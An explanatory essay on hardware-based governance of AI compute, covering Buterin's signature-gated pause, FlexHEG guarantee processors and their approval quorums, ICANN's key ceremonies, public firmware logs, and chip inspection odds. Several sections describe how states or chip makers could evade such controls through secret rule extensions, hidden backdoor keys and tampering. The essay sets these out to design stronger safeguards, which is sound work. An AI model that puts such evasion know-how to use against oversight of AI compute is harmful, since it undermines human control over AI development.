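Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a very different proposal in January 2025. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time, to give people longer to prepare for dangerous AI. Under his plan, quoted by Windows Central, industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if it received signatures every week from all three of the major international bodies involved, at least one of them non-military.

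All three bodies would have to sign, in effect a 3-of-3 rule, so any one of them could start a pause by withholding its signature, which suits an emergency brake. Unusually, the signatures would be "device-independent", meaning that the same ones would work on every chip in the world. A million chips would need three signatures a week instead of two billion a day, and officials could debate each week's decision.

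*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could require several states' approval for particular actions, such as large new training runs, and that a quorum of states could also set the chips' rules. Approving individual training runs would need far fewer decisions than licensing every chip, and a refusal would stop one project without shutting down the chips that hospitals and banks use. But the states would need to know enough about the project to judge it, and a state could refuse approval just to hold back a competitor. With a 2-of-3 rule, two allied states could approve each other's runs and always reject the third's.

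### A licence for every chip or none

Buterin's signatures would prevent most of the selective abuses that buyers fear, because a signature that kept anybody's covered chips running would keep everybody's running. The three bodies could not cut off one country's hospitals or one newspaper, or threaten a single customer to extract a payment. A government that influenced one of the bodies could stop its rivals' chips only by stopping its own covered chips too. This would strongly deter a country with large data centres, but would be a weaker deterrent for a country with few.

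The three bodies could cheat during a pause by signing secretly and giving the signatures only to a favoured laboratory. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could find and use them. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing anything else.

Because the same signatures work for every covered chip, the system is of little use against an individual offender. If one data centre broke an agreed limit on training, the key holders could stop it only by stopping every covered chip, including those of people who had kept to the agreement. They would be very unlikely to do that for a single violation. The signatures would not help with export controls either, because a smuggler in Shenzhen could download the same ones as an honest customer in Singapore. Inspectors,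 electricity companies and courts would still have to deal with individual cases.

Signatures that work on every chip are also harder to protect against reuse. They can't contain a nonce that one chip has just generated, so they would have to carry a date or a serial number. If a chip only counted the signatures it had used, its owner could keep the chip in storage for a year and then use the 52 weekly signatures saved in that time during a pause. To prevent this, the chip would need a reliable clock that its owner could not set back.

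Using different keys for different batches of chips, another of Petrie's defences against theft, might offer a compromise. If each batch went to a particular country, the holders could switch off that country's chips by refusing to sign for its batch. If the maker instead assigned ten keys to chips at random, every large customer would have some chips under each key. The holders could not target a customer, but could still cut computing power by about 90% by refusing to sign for nine of the ten keys. A small customer with only a few chips might lose all of them or none. Everyone would also have to trust that the maker's assignment was random.

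### How ICANN shares custody of the internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, has shared custody of a signing key since 2010. The naming system translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and signatures let software check that nobody has altered the results. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that a single key at the top of the system signs other keys, which sign the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .fr. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) runs the top key, and the American company Verisign holds the keys below it.

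PTI's staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year to sign the next three months' keys, alternating between secure sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The signing key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without disclosing the key. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people in four roles to get at the device and switch it on. (IANA is the name of the function that PTI performs.)

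| Role | What they control | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Entry to the safe room, with a witness | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry to the safe room, with the administrator | 1 |
| Safe controllers | The safes that contain the device and the deposit boxes | 2, one from each of two pairs |
| Crypto Officers | Physical keys to deposit boxes that contain activation credentials | 3 of the 7 for that site |

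Each Crypto Officer has a metal key to a box in the building, not a piece of the signing key. The box contains a credential that helps to activate the device. Another seven volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, have shares of a separate key that protects the backups. If every working device failed, five of these holders would have to combine their shares to recover the signing key. Only this backup arrangement uses secret sharing as in the example with the line. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the holders to prove every year that they still have their shares.

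All 21 volunteers must be independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them under 17 countries, including China, the United States, Zimbabwe and Chile. Four officers took part in the April 2025 ceremony in Virginia, according to LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry. PTI also lets outsiders watch the ceremonies. For one in April 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the computer logs and certificates for the destruction of two old devices.

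The 2020 practice statement puts the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The rest of the protection comes from the other roles. The calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent, so it doesn't cover a government that pressures everyone at once.

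The location of the sites is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to copy this arrangement for AI chips. The policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the device, and both sites are in the United States. It also sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344. American officials could therefore activate the device without any foreign officer's cooperation if they were willing to break open the safes. Threshold signing could avoid this problem, because each government could keep its share in its own country and send only its part of each signature.

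The officers also have limited power to block a ceremony. Under a 3-of-7 rule, five officers should be able to stop one by not attending, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to drill open the deposit boxes if too few officers can come and there is no time to reschedule, as long as it films the process. If neither site is usable, the operator can create a temporary signing key elsewhere and publish its public half. These exceptions are sensible for a system that must never stop, but they mean that the quorum depends partly on the operator's promise to respect it. A chip's licence authority could not use the temporary-key method if the factory had permanently built the old public key into the chip.

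The work is also much less contentious than licensing. The policy allows PTI to use the root key only to sign the root zone's set of keys or to prove that it has the root key. The officers make sure the operator follows the script, but they don't decide which countries may use the internet. A licence authority's key holders would have to make decisions of that kind, and some would have strong reasons to refuse. Fifteen years of successful ceremonies are good evidence that people from different countries can look after a key together, but weak evidence that rival governments could agree on when to use one.

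A quarterly ceremony would also be too slow for Buterin's weekly approvals. PTI only has to be able to arrange a ceremony with 30 days' notice. This is enough because each ceremony produces signatures in advance, each valid for at most 21 days. Licence holders could also meet every three months and sign 13 weekly licences at once. But if they handed over all 13 immediately, they could not begin a pause until the next meeting. If they gave the licences to a custodian to release one at a time, that custodian could stop every chip without anyone else's agreement.

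## Who may change the rules a chip enforces

A weekly licence controls only whether a chip may run. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the proposed design whose rules can change after sale, would also check what the chip is computing. Whoever approved rule changes could therefore forbid one kind of computing everywhere and still allow the rest.

### How a FlexHEG works

The AI chip sits inside a sealed case called the secure enclosure, along with its memory and a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block them, or sign statements about them.

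A rule might limit any training run to 10²⁶ operations. A single chip can't enforce this because a large run is spread over thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way for the chips to keep a joint count. Each chip's guarantee processor counts that chip's operations and attaches a log to any data it sends to another chip. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping a separate entry for each source so that it counts nothing twice. If the next step would take the total past the limit, the processor blocks it.

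A developer might stop training just under the limit, export the half-trained model and load it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose delaying the use of large amounts of outside data, perhaps by three months. Ten runs of 10²⁶ operations, each continuing the last, would then involve nine delays, totaling 27 months.

The enclosure protects all this from the chip's owner. It might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it, and a battery that keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the system detected tampering, it would erase the device's secret keys, including the one it uses to sign statements. It could also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

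Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor accepts updates from outside, so if its firmware could blow the fuses, whoever signed the firmware could destroy every chip at once. With the two systems separate, the signers could still stop the chips, but a later update could restart them.

Physical protection is the least certain part of the design. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would be the most secure option, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. It would be faster to put the processor in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, and firms other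 than the chip maker might be able to build such a card.

Owners would have to install a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the AI chip. The processor would accept an update only if enough approved parties had signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each party signs with its own key instead of sharing a threshold key. An update can also change the list of approved signers and the number of signatures needed, whereas the keys in Petrie's off-switch design are printed into the licence blocks and cannot change.

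### From one automatic rulebook to three kinds of agreement

The idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. He imagined a device with no software bugs or physical weaknesses that would apply an internationally agreed ruleset by itself. It would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also limit what future rules could contain, so nobody could add a reporting requirement later.

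*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report that Dalrymple co-wrote, proposes a similar design. A quorum would sign every update, tampering would permanently disable the chip, and no information would leave without the owner's permission. Owners could always go back to a permanently approved set of minimal rules. The team was also building a demonstration device for under $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. The device was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

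ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, published in April 2025, which loosened the definition of a FlexHEG. The device no longer had to destroy the chip or enforce rules, and could instead just help its owner prove things to other people. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements that would use the device in different ways.

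| Kind of agreement | If an owner tries to break a rule | Who gains power over the owner's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | The computation runs, but the owner can't prove compliance | Nobody |
| Agreed ruleset | The guarantee processor blocks the computation | Whoever approves the rules, over all chips together |
| Discretionary enforcement, such as licences | An authority can withhold permission | The authority, over any chip it chooses |

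Under verification, owners always know what they are being asked to prove and can decline. If they do, other states would have to respond in other ways, such as abandoning their own commitments. A government could still order its own companies to hand over proofs, and a FlexHEG would make compliance with such an order easier to check. Aarne and Petrie think this adds little, because a determined state can already carry out extensive surveillance.

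A ruleset gives its approvers easy and far-reaching control over what everyone computes. It also binds the approvers' own chips, so no state can abandon the agreement overnight. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a failure that benefits only one side. A state might secretly find a flaw, escape the rules on its own chips, and then veto changes to the rules that still bound the others.

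Discretionary mechanisms are the most open to abuse because they can single out one owner, but they can also solve a problem that general rules can't. If a government reports that 10,000 chips have gone missing, its rivals may suspect that it has hidden them. A verifiable refusal to license those chips would reassure the rivals that nobody was using them. Aarne and Petrie suggest region locking as a less intrusive discretionary mechanism, because the operator of the landmark servers could exclude a place but not a particular customer. That works only if the messages don't identify the chips that sent them.

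Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise called a binding commitment. An owner locks its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock, and can prove to others that it is in place. Two rival states could each do this on condition that the other did the same. If both promised to renew well before the period ended, a missed renewal would give the other side some warning. Neither state would gain power over the other's chips. One would have to go first, however, so the researchers suggest they take turns locking part of their stock.

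### Five states and one refusal

Aarne and Petrie consider many ways to approve a ruleset, and the differences are easiest to see in a dispute. Suppose five states, A to E, approve the rules for all FlexHEG chips. The current rules limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations and expire on 31 March. E refuses to sign a renewal, perhaps because it wants a higher or lower limit.

Under a unanimity rule, all five states must sign every change. This protects E from a rule aimed at its own companies, but it lets the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. If renewal needs unanimity too, E's refusal stops every chip worldwide on 1 April, so E could demand almost anything in return for its signature. If E had secretly found a way around the rules, it could let everyone else's chips stop and keep using its own.

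Majority voting removes that threat. If four of the five signatures are enough, A, B, C and D can renew the rules, and E's chips continue under a limit that E rejected. But the same four states could pass a rule that slowed down an AI model used mainly in E, perhaps to force E to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, although states that couldn't predict who would be outvoted might accept majority rule. When *k* of *n* votes can pass a change, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. That is two here, since the other four states could pass a change without E. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which would be one. Votes could also be weighted, and smaller states could share a single seat.

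The dispute arises only because the rules expire. If they did not, E's refusal would leave the old rules in force, but owners could also ignore any new rule they disliked. E could agree to a lower limit, wait until the other four had installed it, and be the only state still able to train larger models. An expiry date forces everyone to update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest firmware versions expire after about a month, so that repairs reach every chip quickly, and that later versions last longer as the firmware becomes more reliable.

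The basic design requires all five states to approve new rules but lets a majority extend the existing ones. On 31 March, A, B and C sign an extension, and the chips keep running under the old limit. E has prevented a change, but it hasn't stopped anyone's computing or obtained the limit it wanted.

If an extension needed only one signature, no state could block it, but any state could cheat. E might publicly sign a stricter update and then secretly extend the old rules for chips in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. As with licences, requiring more signatures would make cheating harder and blocking easier.

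Attesting each chip's firmware would help expose a secret extension, but E could claim that the hidden chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks any signature that conflicts with an earlier one. They leave the details to further research.

Some people might welcome E's power to stop everything, arguing that if AI development could endanger all of humanity, it should proceed only with the consent of every major power. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if chips for AI research were separate from those that run finished models. E's refusal would then close the laboratories on 1 April but leave hospital systems working.

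### Protections that no vote can remove

A baseline ruleset is a permanent set of minimal rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow outside connection, as well as models that authorities had permanently approved. When E's refusal took effect, a hospital could keep using its approved diagnostic model and a university could run whatever it liked on a few machines, but large training runs would stop. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no group of approvers could ban every use of small models. The baseline would also make majority voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could let its rules lapse and operate under the baseline. A major state probably wouldn't stay on the baseline for long, because it would lose its frontier research.

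The baseline is hard to choose. Owners could escape most of the control by letting the rules lapse if it allows too much, while a baseline that allows too little protects almost nobody. Mistakes in it are also nearly impossible to fix, because an owner who can always return to the baseline can't be made to install a corrected version. A model found to be dangerous years after its approval would still be allowed. If each state could grant permanent approvals by itself, states could exempt their own projects. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too hard for early versions of the technology, though designers might add one later.

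A ratchet is a rule that the restrictions can only become looser. The easiest way to create one is to drop compulsory updates, so that owners install only the changes that suit them. E's refusal would then have no effect on existing chips, because nothing would expire. But the other four states couldn't lower the limit if runs below 10²⁶ operations proved dangerous, and owners could keep firmware with a known flaw. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a serious accident, when governments might ban nearly all large-scale computing at first and add exceptions as they learned more. If each exception needed all five signatures, E could keep the original ban in force worldwide. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues used "ratchet" for the opposite danger, that each update makes the rules more intrusive.

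Rules about future rules would protect E more directly. The other four could outvote it on ordinary matters, but the guarantee processor would reject any update that singled E out. But a processor can only test for precise conditions, and "unfair to one state" isn't one. It could more easily check that a number stayed within a fixed range. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes to such numbers could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole firmware.

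That arrangement has a loophole if the thresholds aren't chosen carefully, because anyone who can replace the whole firmware can also replace the code that counts signatures or checks the range. E's protection would be only as strong as the threshold for a full update, unless part of the firmware could never change.

### Fast updates and lasting promises

In *flexHEG*, a talk he gave in February, Dalrymple (2025) set out what a device should guarantee to owners and governments. Owners should be able to trust that the device will never help anyone spy on them covertly, even after later updates. It should work in a data centre that receives data but sends none out. It should stop a computation only under openly disclosed policies, with no "secret lever" that lets an authority shut down somebody's AI service. Governments should be able to block forbidden computations even if the owner has covert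 help from another state.

The disclosure would be incomplete, because Dalrymple would let policies include confidential test material. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. But secrecy would keep an owner from fully checking in advance which models would fail, and a biased test might give whoever wrote it some hidden control over which models pass.

He also wanted the authorities to be able to update policies about every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an AI catastrophe. He thought the rules for approving updates should be changeable too, with "a quorum to change the quorum", so control could begin with one state or a few and widen without new hardware.

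Suppose that the United States alone signs updates for the first FlexHEG chips, and later signs one that requires three of five states to sign future updates. Chips that install it will reject updates signed only by the United States, but other chips will still accept them, so the change is complete only when every chip has updated. Nothing in the design would make the United States give up its control. If four of the five states could change the membership, they could remove the fifth. If membership changes needed all five signatures, the fifth could block its own removal, but it could also keep out a sixth state.

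Updating rules within minutes is hard to combine with the three-month interval in the 2025 reports, because an owner whose rules are valid for three months can ignore an emergency update until they expire. To make a ten-minute policy binding, the chip would have to stop or fall back to a baseline soon after it missed an update. The owner would then face about 13,000 renewal deadlines every three months instead of one. A one-way connection could deliver the updates to an isolated data centre, but a fault in it would interrupt work within minutes. Owners and approving governments also could not examine a new policy properly in ten minutes unless they had prepared it beforehand.

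Dalrymple's other aim, that updates could permanently restrict future policies, conflicts with the first. If the approvers had promised never to restrict groups of fewer than 1,000 chips and a dangerous system then appeared on 500, even a fast update couldn't stop it. If the approvers could override their promise in an emergency, it would last only until enough of them declared one. A permanent ban on making chips report their locations would be less of a problem, because it would rarely get in the way of a shutdown, though it would make smuggled chips harder to find.

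Two months after the talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged important parts of Dalrymple's original vision probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, because a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of AI models are also too loosely defined to check automatically. Some information would therefore have to go to an authority. Physical inspections would be needed too, because nobody could justifiably trust a new device without them, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. Avoiding such a register had been one of the attractions of the original idea. The researchers added that states might see an internationally binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty.

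They were also doubtful about permanent limits on updates. Engineers would need a formal language precise enough to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home". They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because it could never be changed. Even if engineers managed this, the people who control the rules might choose not to accept such limits.

The researchers concluded that, for now, the best way to keep to the spirit of Dalrymple's idea was probably to use FlexHEGs only for verification, and perhaps for binding commitments, without compulsory updates. In the five-state example, E could then refuse to renew the agreement without stopping anyone's chips, but the other four states couldn't use the chips to impose a new limit on E.

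## How outsiders can check what the chip does

A chip's voting rules exist only as code and circuits that somebody else built. Five governments could split a licence key so that any three can sign, while the chip's maker secretly adds a second public key and keeps the matching signing key. The chip would pass every ordinary test because it accepts the governments' licences and rejects forgeries, but the maker could license any chip it likes. Testers could expose the second key from outside only by guessing a valid signature for it, which is no more feasible than forging the governments' own. A chip that skips the signature check when it receives a secret input would be just as hard to catch. Guarding the key shares carefully prevents neither backdoor, so outsiders need a way to see inside the chip.

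### From source code to running firmware

Petrie and Aarne give a routine for counting approvals that is only a few dozen lines long. It computes the digest of an update, skips any signature from an unlisted or repeated signer, and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures. A programmer could check the routine in minutes. But another part of the firmware might let an update in by a different route, so reviewers have to read all of the firmware's source code (the form of a program that people write and read). This is a good reason to keep the firmware small.

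The chip runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. A dishonest maker could publish clean source and compile something else. Reproducible builds let outsiders detect this. The maker publishes the exact compiler version and settings, and removes anything that varies from one build to the next, such as the time of compilation. Anyone who compiles the source should then get an identical file, which they can confirm by comparing its digest with that of the maker's file. Volunteers at Debian, which publishes a version of the Linux operating system, have worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. A corrupted compiler could still insert the same hidden code into everyone's build, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned in a 1984 lecture, so careful checkers also rebuild the compiler using an unrelated one.

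An outsider can then use attestation to connect the file to a particular chip, by comparing the digest in the chip's signed statement with the digest of the file they built. Nvidia's attestation service offers less, because its reference values come from unpublished source code. A pass is good evidence that the chip is running Nvidia's firmware, but not of what that firmware does.

### Public logs of updates

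A maker could publish one update and secretly send a different one to a single customer. The secret update would have a genuine signature, and nobody else would see the file. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can show a signature to prove that a key holder signed an update, but proving that the holder did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that contains the signing key.

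A public log avoids the need for that proof by making unpublished updates useless. The chip accepts an update only with evidence that the update's digest appears in a list that anyone can read and that can only grow. The log's operator combines the digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one final digest depends on every entry. For a log of a million updates, the chip needs only 20 digests from the operator to recompute the final one. Altering an old entry would change the final digest. The operator might still show one customer a separate log, so independent witnesses sign the final digest and the chip checks their signatures too. Web browsers such as Chrome already apply a similar rule to the certificates that identify websites.

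Such a log would help with the hidden data centre in the five-state example, where state E secretly extended the old rules. If the chips there required a log entry signed by witnesses from the other states, E would have to publish the extension for it to work. The log wouldn't stop E from signing the extension, and somebody would have to monitor the log to notice it. A digest alone would show only that an update existed, so the source code would need to be published too.

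Logging firmware so that outsiders can check it is still a proposal for AI servers. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open hardware, lists an October conference talk on the firmware of server-management controllers by Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense. Makers now sign that firmware as one block. The two engineers would log each software package in it separately, so that outsiders could see which part had changed.

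### Open designs that already exist

Firmware checks depend on the chip's circuits, including the permanent memory that contains the public key. Designers describe circuits in text files much like source code, which they can also publish. A factory needs confidential tools and component libraries to turn the text into a physical layout, so outsiders can't reproduce a chip's layout as exactly as its firmware.

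OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, the component that starts first and checks whatever starts after it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebook laptops now contain an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that researchers at the German institute attacked both engineering samples and finished chips before the launch. They worked with the design teams, who strengthened the chip in response. An outside laboratory could test any chip this way, but because OpenTitan's design is published, other experts can also compare the laboratory's findings with the design.

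Caliptra is a block of circuitry that designers can include in data-centre chips, such as GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. Its specification, circuit design and firmware are public, and outside auditors have reviewed the design and the firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Anyone can contribute, but the four founders settle major technical disputes by a three-quarters vote. All four are American companies, so the Chinese or French government could inspect Caliptra but would have no say in what goes into it.

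seL4 is a kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a device may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a mathematical proof that its code, fewer than 10,000 lines, does what its specification requires. A computer checked every step. This is much stronger evidence than testing, which covers only the cases that testers try. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, however, and it can't show that the specification is a good one. If a specification said that either of two keys could approve an update, a proof would faithfully confirm that both keys worked.

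### What AI chips use in 2026

OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 have not yet made any leading AI chip open to inspection. According to lowRISC, the British non-profit that coordinates OpenTitan, Google expected to start using OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026, and Caliptra already reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. OpenTitan may have come closest to an AI chip at Rivos, a start-up that designs data-centre processors. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos made a root of trust based on one of the project's designs in October 2025. Caliptra's founders include the two largest American sellers of AI chips, but the project's 2025 and 2026 materials do not list any AI chip that ships with it. seL4 is a candidate for FlexHEG's future guarantee processors.

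Adopting Caliptra would open only part of a chip to inspection. The rest of the chip's start-up system measures its own firmware and passes the results to Caliptra, which records and signs them. A designer could include a perfect copy of Caliptra and still hide a key in the proprietary circuits around it.

Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small control processors, and that the one that communicates with the server can access everything on the chip, including its memory. Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of these processors' security logic, but outsiders can't check the proofs without the code. Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux driver and Fleet Intelligence agent, which both run on the server, but not that of the firmware inside the GPU.

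VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, encrypts all the links between them. This encryption protects customers from a cloud company that tries to spy on them, but it doesn't help a government that suspects Nvidia itself. Engineers also still have trouble binding separate components into one trusted system in which nobody can substitute a component or relay another one's answers, according to the abstract of an Nvidia talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing.

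FlexHEG's designers would let outsiders examine only the guarantee processor, which is much smaller than the AI chip. The chip's maker could then keep its valuable designs private. Since all data would pass through the guarantee processor, no secret command could reach the AI chip without going through it.

### A public standard with a suspected backdoor

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone can recognise a backdoor. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The specification didn't convincingly explain the origin of two of its constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have given them a hidden mathematical relationship. Anyone who knew the relationship could have used a short run of output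 to predict everything that followed. Nobody could find the relationship from the constants alone, so outsiders could neither prove the backdoor existed nor rule it out. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after newspapers had reported on leaked NSA documents about weakening encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie still describe the deliberate weakness as speculation.

A flaw like this could break a shared licence key. In the earlier example of joint signing, holder 1 picked the random number 6 and sent 10, which is 6 plus 28 times its secret share, modulo 11. Someone who predicted the 6 could subtract it and find that the share was 8. Under the FROST specification, holders mix their secret share into each random number, which protects them if their devices actually do this.

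An unexplained choice can also be innocent. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions about DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s that the NSA had influenced. Researchers later found that its unexplained constants made it stronger against an attack that was not public when DES was designed, although its short key was a real weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to review a FlexHEG design together and demand a reason for every choice. They expect very suspicious states to accept only a new design that those states helped create. Joint review matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, because mathematicians can prove far less about physical defences than about code.

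### Inspecting finished chips

Even when a design is sound, a factory can alter it. Aarne and Petrie propose posting observers from each major bloc at every production site, and having someone other than the manufacturer test each guarantee processor. Inspectors would also examine about 1 in 1,000 finished devices much more closely, feeding them unexpected inputs, confirming that tampering disables them, and comparing detailed images of their circuits with the approved design.

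If inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*, they miss a particular altered chip with probability 1 − *p*. They miss all *n* altered chips with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips have been altered and inspectors pick 1 in 1,000 chips at random, the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie reach the same figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the chance that inspectors pick none. With 5,000 altered chips, the chance of catching at least one rises to 99.3%.

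Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by fully imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten of them, they would check 1 in 10,000 chips overall for alterations visible only in the images.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

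The size of the production run doesn't affect these odds. Sampling works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but poorly against a thief who needs only one to steal a valuable model. Assigning chips to customers at random would add some protection, because someone who altered a hundred chips couldn't be sure of receiving any of them.

The figures also hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they pick. Researchers have shown that some alterations leave the visible wiring unchanged, so the true odds of detection are lower. If the approved design itself contains a backdoor, every chip will match it and sampling won't reveal the backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the rules on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The regular structure of FPGAs might make alterations easier to spot, and outsiders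 could audit the configuration separately.

### Two processors from rival blocs

States that won't trust any single design could use two. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which everything passes through two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, that follow the same specification. If their outputs differ, the device locks. An American processor with a hidden key might approve an unlicensed computation, but the Chinese one would not, and the computation would stop. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

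Requiring both processors to agree is a 2-of-2 rule in hardware, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by designing its processor to disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and a majority vote, so that one sabotaged processor could not stop the device. That would require a third maker that each bloc trusted not to side with the other.

The matching is also difficult. Even two uncompromised processors would produce different outputs if they generated random numbers separately, so they would need a way to use the same ones. The pair would also run only as fast as the slower processor. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the integration for later work. They hope that security hardware will be cheap enough, compared with the AI chip, to make duplicating it affordable, and give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10%.

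Both sides also have to trust the case around the processors, because anyone who could get inside might bypass the comparison. Each bloc could build a case, with one placed inside the other. Alternatively, each could build the cases for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject having each bloc build its rival's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them and use it to restrict the rival's computing.

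### How strong the physical protection is

Commercial AI chips offer little protection against an owner who physically tampers with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. It also says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory private and check their code.

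The small security modules that banks and governments use to guard keys have much stronger cases. The American standard FIPS 140 rates such devices from level 1 to level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so their strength is hard to judge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cautions that the current version, FIPS 140-3, was not written explicitly with attacks by states in mind.

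An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which makes it harder to enclose. The case needs openings for cooling air or liquid, and an attacker might use them too. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keeping the coolant in a sealed loop that transfers its heat through the case wall. A larger case around many chips would be quicker to design, but if one chip broke, technicians might have to open the case or abandon the working chips inside.

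Making tampering detectable is easier than preventing it. Data centres already have cameras, and inspectors could add seals like those used on nuclear materials. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating seals on thousands of machines unnoticed would be much harder. Cameras and seals would suit an agreement that only requires verification, since inspectors could report a broken seal and other states could respond. They wouldn't stop an owner willing to break the agreement openly.

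### Prototypes and funding

The known prototypes fall well short of a complete FlexHEG. One monitors an AI chip's power use in fine detail. Its readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it can't block a forbidden computation by itself. The US Defense Department's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes the department's GUARD project to build a prototype GPU that resists outside interference and data theft, for both military and commercial devices in the field. That protection wouldn't by itself enforce any rules against the chip's owner. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, still lists a tamper-resistant GPU module as a project for someone to undertake. It cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop protection against states, the same range that CNAS gave in 2024.

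Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working FlexHEG at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the case, the guarantee processor and the software that records each computation total 38 to 78 person-years, not counting the work of writing the automatic rule checks or combining the parts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a public programme of about $30 million over three years to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into a product. The programme would work in the open so that outside experts could test the design and come to trust it.

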